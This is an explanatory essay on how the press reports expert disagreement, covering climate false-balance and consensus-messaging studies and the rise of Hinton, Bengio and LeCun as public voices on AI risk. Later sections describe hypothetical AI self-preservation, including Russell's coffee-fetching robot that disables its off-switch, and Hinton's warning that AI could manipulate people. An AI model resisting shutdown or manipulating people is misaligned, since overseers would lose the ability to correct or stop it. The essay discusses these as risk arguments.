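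For *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (2019), Petersen, Vincent and Westerling searched roughly 100,000 English-language media articles published up to 2016 for the names of 386 prominent "contrarians" and the 386 most-cited authors in a set of about 200,000 climate papers. The contrarians appeared in 26,072 articles, 49 per cent more than the 17,530 in which the scientists appeared.

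Most of that gap came from blogs and smaller outlets. In 30 mainstream sources the two groups were almost level, at 2,482 articles to 2,463. The contrarian list also included politicians and business people, whom reporters quote for other reasons. Petersen and colleagues then compared mainstream coverage of the 224 contrarians who had published at least one climate paper with coverage of the 224 most-cited scientists. The scientists led by 38 per cent, a much smaller margin than in citations, where they had more than seven times as many.

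The comparison has a built-in problem, which *Addendum* (2020) discusses. The study chose the contrarians for being publicly contrarian and the scientists for being cited by other scientists, so the contrarians would be expected to do relatively well in the press. There are also far fewer contrarians than climate scientists, so if reporters want one of each, they will call the same few contrarians repeatedly but spread their other calls among thousands of scientists. The study also counts a mention even if the article mocks the person. It is therefore better evidence of who was visible than of how reporters treated them.

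Petersen and colleagues read the full text of 2,256 articles from six large news organisations and found that only about 7 per cent named people from both lists, or 12 per cent in the *Wall Street Journal*. These are minimum figures, because a reporter may have quoted someone on neither list. Even so, readers probably met the two sides more often in separate articles than in the same one, which complicates the usual picture of false balance.

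### One dissenter in the story

In 2009 Ariel Malka, Jon Krosnick and colleagues at Stanford reported a survey experiment in which people who saw a news story featuring a sceptic thought global warming less serious than people who saw the story without one.

Corbett and Durfee (2004), in *Testing Public (Un)Certainty of Science*, gave 209 people versions of a newspaper story about global warming, some with a disagreeing scientist added and some with other research for context. Readers' sense of how certain the science was varied between versions, but adding the disagreeing scientist alone had no reliable effect. In experiments on the discredited link between vaccines and autism, by contrast, people who read balanced articles thought experts were more divided than people who read one-sided ones.

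Quoting a dissenter may still be defensible, because the readers in these experiments knew nothing about the wider field except what the article told them, and they might have put the dissenter in perspective if they had been told how many experts took each side. In what media scholars call weight-of-evidence reporting, the journalist quotes both sides but also states where most experts stand. The BBC and the US network NPR have both adopted guidance along these lines.

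Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested the remedy under ideal conditions. Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, began with film critics because their opinions are not politically charged. Participants estimated the overall score out of 100 for each of ten unnamed films, five with mostly good reviews and five with mixed ones. One group saw only a table giving the exact number of positive, mixed and negative reviews for each film. A second group also saw two short excerpts, clearly labelled as coming from the most positive and most negative reviews.

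The excerpts should have made no difference, since the table already included those two critics and participants knew how Koehler had chosen them. But people who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones. Psychologists usually measure such effects with Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. At a d of 0.2, about 58 per cent of one group score above the other group's average, and at 0.9 about 82 per cent do. Koehler's three versions of the experiment gave 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59, with the largest effect when participants had to rate each excerpt and so had to read it properly. Most people read quotations more attentively than statistics, so a real news story might have an effect nearer the top of that range, though Koehler did not test one.

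In the second study, 402 people read one of four statements about economics, along with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel was nearly unanimous on a carbon tax and surge pricing but split on robots and the minimum wage. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side perceived less agreement, and on the near-unanimous issues they were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that the share who saw a consensus fell by about a third.

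Koehler suggests several possible reasons but does not try to choose among them. One is that people are bad at allowing for how an example was chosen, even when they know how. In an older experiment, participants who watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard thought worse of prison guards in general, although they had been told he was unusual. Two opposed comments may also lead people to picture the field as two camps and shift their estimates of expert opinion towards an even split. Or the conflict may make everything feel less certain.

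A weight-of-evidence statement can still help. Northwestern University researchers found that presenting a contrarian view alongside the mainstream one led people to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change, according to *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022). The psychologist David Rapp and colleagues also found that readers gave less weight to deniers when a statement emphasised the broad agreement of experts, as the university's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes. This is consistent with Koehler's findings because the two studies made different comparisons. Koehler found that people who read two quotations along with the figures perceived less consensus than people who read the figures alone. Rapp's group compared balanced reports with and without a statement of the consensus, and found that the statement partly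 offset the effect of the balanced format.

The Northwestern pattern held regardless of the source of the contrarian view. If that is generally true, a dissenter's fame may matter less than the dissent itself, and Seitz's career at the Academy may have done more to get him into the newspaper than to persuade readers.

In 1998 Seitz wrote the covering letter for a petition against the Kyoto climate treaty, which its organisers circulated with an article laid out like one from the National Academy's journal. The Academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition. The organisers eventually claimed more than 30,000 signatures from people with science degrees, few of whom had worked on the climate. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) reports two experiments, with 207 and 755 Americans, that used a false petition of this kind. In both, seeing the petition lowered people's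 estimates of how many climate scientists agreed on climate change. In the larger one, it also reduced belief in human causes, concern, and willingness to support measures against warming. The samples leaned liberal and well educated, so most participants probably accepted the science beforehand. Conservatives may be more easily swayed, because McCright (2020) found that a message denying human-caused climate change had more influence on them than on moderates or liberals.

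### The gateway belief model

In 2002 the political strategist Frank Luntz advised Republicans to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue" because he thought voters would change their views on global warming if they came to believe the science was settled. Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz, Geoffrey Feinberg and Edward Maibach proposed a similar idea in 2015, the gateway belief model. They call a person's estimate of how many scientists agree a gateway because a change in it leads to changes in other beliefs.

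The model works in two stages. Suppose a woman thinks that about two thirds of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, then reads that 97 per cent do and raises her estimate. In the first stage, she becomes a little more confident that the warming is happening and that people are causing it, and a little more worried. In the second, those changes make her somewhat more willing to support public action. The message tells her only what share of climate scientists agree, and does not mention policy or argue that warming is dangerous. According to the model, she infers the rest herself.

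In the 2015 experiment, 1,104 Americans answered the same questions about climate change twice. In between, most of them read a message giving the 97 per cent figure in one of several formats, such as plain text or a pie chart, while a control group did something unrelated. To disguise the purpose, the researchers mixed in questions on other topics and told participants that they would see a random statement from a large database. People who saw the message raised their estimates of scientific agreement, Republicans more than Democrats. The size of the rise predicted changes in belief and worry, which predicted changes in support for action.

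The control group was much smaller than the treated group, which made effects harder to detect reliably. Three of the four researchers therefore repeated the experiment on 6,301 people, divided equally. *The gateway belief model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) reports an effect that shrinks from perceived scientific agreement to personal belief to support for action. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 17 percentage points, against less than one point in the control group. On scales from 1 to 7, belief that people cause global warming rose by 0.27, against 0.07 in the control group, and support for action rose by 0.11, against 0.03. Worry rose by 0.28, but it also rose by 0.18 in the control group, who had only sorted words, perhaps because answering questions about global warming made them think about it.

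The effect shrinks at each step because the model multiplies coefficients that are smaller than one. Each coefficient gives the change in one variable, in standard deviations, associated with a change of one standard deviation in the variable before it. The message had a coefficient of 0.40 on people's estimates of agreement, and those estimates had a coefficient of 0.10 on support for action, counting all paths between them. The message's effect on support through those estimates is therefore 0.40 × 0.10, or 0.04.

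The first link in the chain is nearly a memory test, because the researchers told people that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree and asked them a few minutes later what percentage agree. Some participants may have typed in the number without believing it. The later links are open to doubt because the researchers assigned the message at random, but not how far each person's estimate moved, and people who readily revise one answer may readily revise others too. Van der Linden and colleagues reply that measuring changes within each person in a randomised experiment supports a causal reading better than an ordinary survey would. It does, but the links could still arise because some people revise their answers more readily than others.

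Surveys also show that many people believe in global warming without perceiving a scientific consensus about it. *Majority of Americans continue to believe that global warming is real* (Shwartz, 2010) reports a November 2009 poll of 1,055 Americans by Krosnick's team, in which 75 per cent thought that global warming had probably been happening but only 31 per cent thought that most scientists agreed about it. A year earlier, the figures were 80 and 39 per cent. Both falls came almost entirely from the minority who did not trust climate scientists. Krosnick attributes the decline in perceived agreement to the sceptics' campaign. He also suggests that people with little trust in scientists were going by a run of cool weather, which fits the fall in belief at least as well as the campaign does.

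### Beliefs move more than policy does

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how group loyalties shape people's views of science, questioned the model's practical importance in 2015 because campaigners ultimately want support for action. Kahan and colleagues had also argued that people interpret expert opinion to suit their side's values, which implies that a consensus message should push liberals and conservatives further apart. That has mostly not happened. Van der Linden and colleagues found that both groups moved towards the scientists' position. Conservatives had further to go, as their average initial estimate was about 62 per cent agreement among scientists, against 76 per cent for liberals. Most other experiments have found no backlash either.

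Kahan has a much stronger case on policy. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues, combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and collaborators, including van der Linden, published a test of the 97 per cent message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The two studies' effects, in standard deviations, are as follows.

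| Study | Perceived agreement | Belief | Worry | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Linden and colleagues, 6,301 Americans | 0.88 | 0.14 to 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 43 experiments | 0.55 | 0.12 | not covered | not covered |
| Većkalov and colleagues, 27 countries | 0.47 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.05 | no direct effect |

Each time, the message corrects people's picture of what scientists think and changes their own beliefs slightly, but has little or no effect on their support for policy. Defenders of the model can argue that small effects may add up when millions of people hear a message repeatedly, but these experiments mostly measured answers minutes after one message, so they can't show whether the effects accumulate or wear off. Outside the laboratory people also hear the other side, and Van der Linden and colleagues report that a consensus message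 persuades less when someone contests it.

Većkalov and colleagues also tested a stronger message, which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis. It did no better than the original. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to raise concern about AI, because Hinton's and Bengio's warnings resemble the stronger message more than the plain factual one.

A consensus message may also change what people think of the scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that scientists may agree almost unanimously because they are good at finding the truth or because they share a bias. Someone unsure how far to trust climate scientists could reasonably take the level of agreement as evidence of either.

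The researchers surveyed 2,545 Americans. Each participant considered five hypothetical polls of climate scientists, in which 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 per cent agreed that people cause climate change. For each poll, participants rated their own belief and the skill and bias of the scientists on both sides, on scales of 0 to 100. In the 847-person control group, which received no other information, each additional percentage point of agreement raised belief by 0.24 points, or about 11 points between an even split and a 97 per cent majority. The same increase in agreement raised the rated skill of the scientists in the majority by about 7 points and their rated bias by about 5.

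The researchers estimated that 45 per cent of the effect on belief in that group came through participants' changed views of the scientists. The share was 40 per cent in one further sample and only 9 per cent in another, so how much of the persuasion works this way is uncertain. When the hypothetical agreement rose from 97 to 99 per cent, 54 per cent of participants lowered their own belief. Some of this is surely random variation from moving a slider repeatedly, but some people may find 99 per cent suspiciously high. Other participants first read a paragraph about the long history of climate science, which raised belief by about 2.4 points beyond the effect of the consensus figure. Explaining how scientists know something may therefore persuade people more than citing a higher percentage.

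Dissenters can also reach officials directly, as Nierenberg did. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by five critics of mainstream climate science, among them Steven Koonin, a theoretical physicist who had been chief scientist at BP. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report the same day in its proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the basis for US climate regulation. More than 85 scientists wrote a detailed rebuttal. The energy secretary had picked the five critics, so their report is better evidence of the administration's existing views than of the critics' influence on them. But it gave officials a scientific document to cite, which a politician's doubts would not have done.

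### When the experts really are divided

All the remedies so far depend on having a consensus to report. Surveys of AI researchers show wide disagreement about the risk of extinction, so nobody can honestly write that 97 per cent of them agree. A newspaper that quotes Hinton and then LeCun may be giving its readers a fair impression.

Koehler's film experiment offers some support for this, though he designed it for another purpose. The extreme excerpts lowered people's estimates of the well-reviewed films in all three versions, by nearly five points out of 100 in the third. For the films with mixed reviews, the estimates hardly changed in two of the three versions, though these films also scored near the middle of the scale, where a pull towards the middle cannot show. One quotation from each side misleads people about a lopsided field and does much less harm when the field is split, but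 a reader who sees only the two quotations cannot tell which kind of field it is.

Open disagreement can damage scientists' credibility even when it is genuine. In the Orchinik survey, people gave scientists on both sides the lowest average ratings for skill when the scientists were evenly split. When two founders of a field contradict each other, the public may therefore conclude that neither of them really knows, rather than back one of them. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed 48 experiments on scientific uncertainty in 2020 and found that disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects on audiences, while audiences usually responded no worse, and sometimes better, when scientists gave an error margin or a range. Hinton's habit of giving his p(doom) as a range may therefore harm his credibility less than LeCun's contradiction of him does, although none of those experiments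 was about AI pioneers.

How people interpret a disagreement depends on why they think it exists. In 2017 Nathan Dieckmann, Branden Johnson and colleagues asked Americans to explain disputes between experts over 56 forecasts in seven subject areas. People with little education, or who felt they knew little about the topic, tended to blame incompetence. Those who felt well informed more often suspected bias from money or ideology. The most educated people and those with the best reasoning skills were most likely to think that the subject itself was complex and partly unpredictable. AI pioneers disagree about forecasts, so there are good reasons to accept the last explanation in their case. It is also the least dramatic explanation, and Boykoff's account of how editors choose stories suggests that it will get the least coverage.

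Disagreement about a risk also differs from disagreement about a fact. Climate sceptics could use "the experts are divided" as a reason to wait, because most readers wanted to know whether warming was real. A serious split over a risk is closer to a reason for caution, as in Hinton's example of a bus that people avoid because it has a small chance of crashing. If a substantial number of competent people share Hinton's worry about AI, a person can reasonably want precautions without having decided that he is right. LeCun would reply that some warnings do not deserve that weight, and that precautions have drawbacks too. He has a point, since one can always find a few distinguished people to say that something is dangerous, just as one could find a few to say that the climate was safe.

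Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that laypeople who cannot judge the science themselves should assess experts' honesty and their responsiveness to evidence and other people's arguments, as well as their expertise. These tests would have helped readers in 1996, when credentials favoured Seitz. They distinguish less clearly between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, because all three publish their reasons. Bengio has publicly explained why he used to be wrong, which counts in his favour, but a person can respond to evidence and still be mistaken. A more useful test is whether each man answers the others' best argument. LeCun says that engineers can simply leave out the drive to dominate, and Bengio has set out in detail how an AI could come to protect itself without one. A reader who cannot follow the mathematics of neural networks can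 still look for LeCun's answer to Bengio's argument.

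## 2012 to 2022: three researchers become the press's authorities on AI

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun became famous for their work in the field they now argue about, unlike Frederick Seitz, who entered the climate dispute with a reputation from another science. Their public fame came late. For decades most AI researchers thought intelligence would come from logic and hand-written rules, and that neural networks were a dead end.

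In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right answer for about 15 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Google then bought the three researchers' company, according to Callaway, and Facebook hired LeCun in 2013. This gave reporters covering Silicon Valley a reason to call researchers they had previously ignored.

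They also had a good story, because they had been right when nearly everyone else was wrong. In an interview for the Nobel Prize's website, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton compares neural networks to continental drift, which geologists dismissed for decades. But he also advises young researchers that most ideas of this kind turn out to be wrong. Having been right against the majority once is weak evidence of being right in the next dispute, and in this one both sides can claim the same history. LeCun also worked on neural networks through the years when they were out of favor, and he is in the minority again when he says that language models are a dead end.

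### The godfather label

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who taught at Stanford and helped start Google's deep learning group, may have coined Geoffrey Hinton's nickname, "the godfather of deep learning." In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, recorded for an online course launched in 2017, Ng remarks that many people call Hinton this. Ng had just learned that Hinton thought Ng was the first to do so, and was happy to take the credit. Neither gives a date, and several people could have come up with the phrase independently.

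Hinton told the *Daily Telegraph* around that time that he felt "slightly embarrassed" by the name, according to the University of Toronto. When a podcast host asked him in 2025 why people used it, he answered that few researchers had believed neural networks could work (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). He was claiming to be one of those few, which is more modest than claiming to have fathered a technology.

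The Association for Computing Machinery announced on 27 March 2019 that Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had won the Turing Award. Its press release, ACM (2019), was headed "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution", but the press called them godfathers. Bloomberg's *Three ‘Godfathers of Deep Learning’ Selected for Turing Award* says that the three were already often called this, so the prize did not create the name. Within a week, Vanian (2019), in *Eye on A.I.— Celebrating the Godfathers of Deep Learning*, told *Fortune* readers that they were "otherwise known as" the godfathers.

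The nickname also came to cover more than deep learning, which is only one approach to AI. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others had founded AI as a field in the 1950s, mostly on different ideas. Some coverage of the prize, such as ZME Science (2019), had already shortened the phrase to "AI 'godfathers'". The narrower version remained in use, and a podcast from Google's venture-capital arm, GV (2022), introduced Hinton as the godfather of deep learning in April 2022. By the time Kennedy interviewed him in November 2026, he was called the godfather of AI in general, which a reader could reasonably take to mean that he was an authority on everything AI might do.

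The label "godfather of AI" implies that the person helped to make AI and is senior to those now building it. It also suggests some responsibility for how AI turns out, which may be why it suits a warning so well. A headline about a godfather of AI who fears AI has a built-in conflict. The label works less well for LeCun, because a godfather who is pleased with AI is less newsworthy.

It also invites readers to trust the founders' forecasts, though they did not win the prize for forecasting. Hinton told Bloomberg in 2019 that when he worked on backpropagation in the 1980s, he had expected practical uses almost at once. They took about 25 years. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals went on hiring radiologists, and Hinton later conceded that he had spoken too broadly.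 Both times he expected too much too soon, which is a fair objection to his present timelines. In 2019, however, he and Bengio declined to predict when machines would match human intelligence. Both worried about autonomous weapons and thought the benefits of deep learning would outweigh the harm.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, is the "godmother of AI". She led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which AlexNet proved itself, so Hinton's breakthrough depended on her work. She told CBS News in 2023 that she would never call herself that, but that men "are always called godfathers of something". A year later she said that she had cringed and then decided to accept the title for the sake of other women in science, asking, "If women are so readily rejecting that title, where is our voice?" (Fortune's *Godmother of AI wants everyone to have a place in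 the tech transformation* (2024) reports the remark.)

### Who else had a claim

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who spent most of his career in Switzerland, thinks the press and the prize committees have the history of AI wrong. In 1997 he and his student Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory, a neural network design that can retain information over a long sequence. Two decades later, millions of phones used it for speech recognition.

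When Hinton, Bengio and LeCun reviewed deep learning for *Nature* in 2015, Schmidhuber published a critique accusing them of citing one another and passing over earlier inventors. Alexey Ivakhnenko had trained networks with many layers in Soviet Ukraine in the 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, had described the core of backpropagation in 1970. Kunihiko Fukushima had built a forerunner of LeCun's convolutional networks in Japan about ten years later. LeCun told the *New York Times* in 2016 that Schmidhuber was "manically obsessed with recognition" and claimed credit he did not deserve.

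Hinton concedes much of what Schmidhuber's side argues about credit for backpropagation. He told Ng that the version in his own famous paper was mainly David Rumelhart's idea, that Paul Werbos had published the method years earlier, and that David Parker had also found it independently. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers (Ford, 2018), he said that he had seen press reports that he invented backpropagation, and that he had "got too much credit" for it. He and his co-authors contributed in 1986 by showing that a network trained this way could learn something like the meanings of words, and by getting the result into *Nature*, partly because Hinton spent a long time explaining it to a psychologist he guessed would be a referee. He has also said that Terry Sejnowski, with whom he developed one of the networks honoured by his Nobel Prize, could easily have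 shared the prize.

Who gets credit for inventions such as backpropagation affects how people see AI risk, because they count how many pioneers are worried. The credit has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and Hinton would understand neural networks just as well if he had invented nothing. Reporters often note that two of the three godfathers are worried. Schmidhuber, whom the *Guardian* called the "father of AI" in 2023, told the paper that people should not fear the technology. If he had shared the Turing Award, the count would have been two against two.

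### Whom reporters quoted

Most reporting on AI in these years was about business. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute examined 760 articles that six British outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that nearly 60 per cent dealt with a company's products, initiatives or announcements, and that 33 per cent of the separate sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. About 12 per cent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk, so the most familiar voice on AI in Britain may well have been an entrepreneur's.

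Scientists were more prominent in Canada. Guillaume Dandurand, Fenwick McKelvey and Jonathan Roberge studied Canadian coverage from 2012 to 2021 and found that reporters relied heavily on a few star scientists and seldom quoted critics. Newspapers treated AI more as business news than as science. These findings are compatible because the Canadian stars were also in business. Hinton worked for Google, and Bengio had co-founded Element AI, a start-up that sold AI to companies. Classifying either man as only "industry" or only "academia" therefore leaves out part of his work.

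Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues later reviewed 30 studies of AI in the news. Most found that coverage was growing fast, was largely positive, and focused on economics. So Hinton, Bengio and LeCun became familiar names in a press that was mostly enthusiastic about their work, and the public seldom heard any of them oppose it.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed all 208 articles with AI as a central topic that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* published from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 features, including whether it stressed benefits or costs and whom it cited. Benefits received more emphasis in 46 per cent of articles and costs in 37 per cent, and the balance varied widely with whom they cited.

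| Sources cited in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 155 | 51% | 30% |
| Researchers and other experts outside companies | 134 | 43% | 34% |
| Former company employees | 32 | 31% | 56% |
| Government and politicians | 35 | 14% | 63% |
| Only people with a stake in the AI product discussed | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Nobody with such a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

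Most of the rows overlap because an article can cite several kinds of people. Independent researchers were hardly more critical than company staff, and Vicsek and colleagues suggest that this is because many were describing systems they were developing themselves. The table does not show how sources affect a story, because reporters choose sources to suit the story. A reporter writing about a new product calls its maker, and one investigating a scandal looks for former employees. Still, when Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, he moved from the first row to the third, joining the former employees whom reporters were already quoting in stories about harm.

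Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it were usually complaining about hype. AI's shortcomings came up far more often, in 53 per cent of articles. The three papers published little about AI before 2016. The number of articles peaked in 2019, then fell until ChatGPT arrived. On this evidence, regular readers of America's leading newspapers had little reason in mid-2022 to think experts were arguing about extinction.

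### Warnings from outside the field

The argument had nevertheless received a burst of publicity in 2014, when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, and made much the same case about self-preservation that Hinton and Bengio make now. Musk recommended the book on Twitter, saying that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that October he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. In December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

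Leading machine-learning researchers were scornful. Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that most people who asked whether a superintelligent machine might remove its own safeguards were not AI researchers, or even computer scientists.

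LeCun had a point about credentials. Hawking, like Seitz, was a physicist speaking outside his field, and laypeople are right to discount fame earned elsewhere. But this did not answer Bostrom, and it did not apply to everyone making the argument. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, had said much the same thing in a newspaper article he wrote with Hawking that May. Russell replied to Ng that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

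In January 2015 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Hawking and Musk signed it too, so many news reports presented it as another warning of doom, though its text was mild. That November the *New Yorker* published a profile of Bostrom in which Hinton said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He thought such machines would not arrive before 2070, and he kept working on them because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

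Hinton therefore held the core of his present argument eight years before he became famous for it, but he later changed his estimate of when superintelligence would arrive. He told the Nobel interviewer that he had always thought it was far off and wished he had worried sooner. Someone who defers to Hinton on whether machines smarter than people could be controlled is deferring to a long-held view, but his estimates of the timing are newer and have changed a good deal.

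### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun made the insiders' case most fully in September 2019, in a *Scientific American* article written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They wrote that evolution gave humans and other social animals a drive to dominate because it helped them survive. LeCun still argues that engineers can leave this drive out of AI.

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and Russell replied in the comments with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Russell argued that the robot would, if it could, disable a person who might switch it off on the way, even though nobody had given it a survival instinct or a wish for power.

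Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it. A machine that only maximises its score will disable the switch to gain the extra 0.01.

LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build a powerful machine with such an objective and no safeguards. In the example, a designer could subtract a penalty for touching the switch, and any penalty above 0.01 would make the robot leave it alone. But the robot might still lock the door or take a route where nobody can reach it, and each of those would need its own penalty. In *Human Compatible*, published that October, Russell compares the problem to writing tax laws without loopholes, which governments have failed to do for thousands of years. He proposes building machines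 that are unsure what people want. If a person reaches for the switch, such a machine has evidence that it is doing something wrong, and therefore a reason to let the person switch it off.

Bengio joined the thread to ask LeCun how he would answer Russell. Bengio was not yet publicly alarmed, but the reasoning he published in 2026 about why an AI might protect itself is similar to Russell's. LeCun expected engineers to find the loopholes as they went along, as they do with other machines, while Russell thought that a sufficiently capable system would find them first. Neither could point to a real case, because no system in 2019 was capable enough to test either view.

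### What Americans thought in 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who studied the politics of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, before the three researchers won the Turing Award and well before any of them had become known for warning about AI. They asked how likely each of 15 global risks was to occur within ten years and how bad it would be. Each respondent rated only some of the risks, and 573 rated "harmful consequences of AI".

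*Appendix C* of GovAI's survey gives AI an average likelihood of 45 per cent, tied with synthetic biology for last place. Natural disasters averaged 69 per cent and cyber attacks 68. Respondents also rated impact from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic), and AI averaged 2.29. Only the failure to address climate change scored lower, at 2.25, despite 30 years of warnings from scientists who nearly all agreed.

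Respondents could have taken "harmful consequences" to mean anything from a biased hiring program to extinction. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about machines that could do almost any economically useful task better than a typical person, and 12 per cent of the Americans surveyed said that the result would be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. These respondents already took the possibility seriously, and Hinton and Bengio cannot have persuaded them. Hawking, Musk or half a century of films might have, but Zhang and Dafoe did not ask what had influenced their views.

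People close to the technology were less worried, much as the experts had been in 2015. Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering rated AI governance problems as less important than other people did, and those with programming experience were more supportive of developing AI.

The survey also asked how far people trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. University researchers and the US military scored highest, at 1.56 each. Technology companies as a group scored 1.44, Google 1.34 and Facebook 0.85, the lowest. Of the three researchers who would later disagree in public, Bengio had the most trusted kind of employer and LeCun the least trusted. That might have made people less likely to believe LeCun's later reassurances. But Zhang and Dafoe's question was about developing AI, and someone who did not trust Facebook to do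 that might still believe its chief scientist about how a neural network behaves.

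## 2023: Hinton and Bengio warn and LeCun objects

About three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Russell and LeCun argued in the comments under a Facebook post about machines that resist being switched off. By the summer of 2023, newspapers around the world were covering the same argument, and Hinton and Bengio had publicly sided with those who were worried.

### A letter, a resignation and a sentence

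On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, for six months. Bengio signed it, as did Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Hinton did not, and later said that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public while he still had his job. But he was already worried, and told CBS that month that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or fewer.

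On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google. In the interview he talked mostly about dangers other than extinction. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, describes Hinton's fears of lost jobs, of "bad actors" he could not see how to stop, and of fake text and images that would leave ordinary people unable to "know what is true anymore". Hinton also said that companies should not build larger systems until they knew whether they could control them. When the newspaper implied that he had resigned to criticise Google, he corrected it the same day. He wrote that Google had behaved responsibly and that he wanted to discuss the dangers without having to consider the effect on his employer.

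The warning about survival came two days later, at a conference at MIT. In the Associated Press story *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, O'Brien (2023) reports that Hinton argued AI systems will have learned to manipulate people from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli, so they could get people to pull levers the systems could not pull themselves. Hinton said he wished he had a simple solution but was not sure there was one.

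Bengio told the Associated Press the same day that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, but that it would not help simply to say "We're doomed". He had worried for years about jobs, autonomous weapons and biased data, and his main concern that May was that people would use chatbots for disinformation and cyber attacks. By October he was writing in Canada's *Globe and Mail* that his apprehension had grown steadily over the year, and that the major risks kept him awake when he thought about his grandson. Because his views changed over months, anyone who grouped him with Hinton in May would have overstated how much they agreed.

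On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun did not. Its brevity made it easy to sign for people who disagreed about much else, but it gave no argument, probability or policy, so readers could judge it only by who had signed.

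### The Munk Debate

On 22 June in Toronto, Bengio and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had led the campaign for the pause letter, debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat.

LeCun set out his case beforehand in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site. He called making AI safe "just another engineering problem" and said that asking how to do it now was like asking for a safe turbojet in 1930. He expected progress to be gradual, as he still does, so engineers could test systems less intelligent than people in closed environments before improving them. If they could not make such systems safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it", much as governments and companies had given up on nuclear-powered cars and rockets.

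Tegmark had a reply to this in his own interview. He argued that companies that decline to replace their workers, and eventually their managers, with better machines will lose to companies that do, and that the same is true of armies and governments. In his view, people could lose control this way without any machine rebelling. Nuclear cars are a weak precedent against his argument, since no carmaker risked losing its market to a rival that built one.

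LeCun also conceded that chatbots like ChatGPT would be "intrinsically unsafe" if developers could scale them up to human-level intelligence. He thought that they could not, and he bet that better designs would replace these chatbots within five years. He had such a design in mind but had not built it and did not know whether it would work. His reassurance therefore depended on a forecast about technology. About a year and a half before the five years are up, the leading AI systems are still language models.

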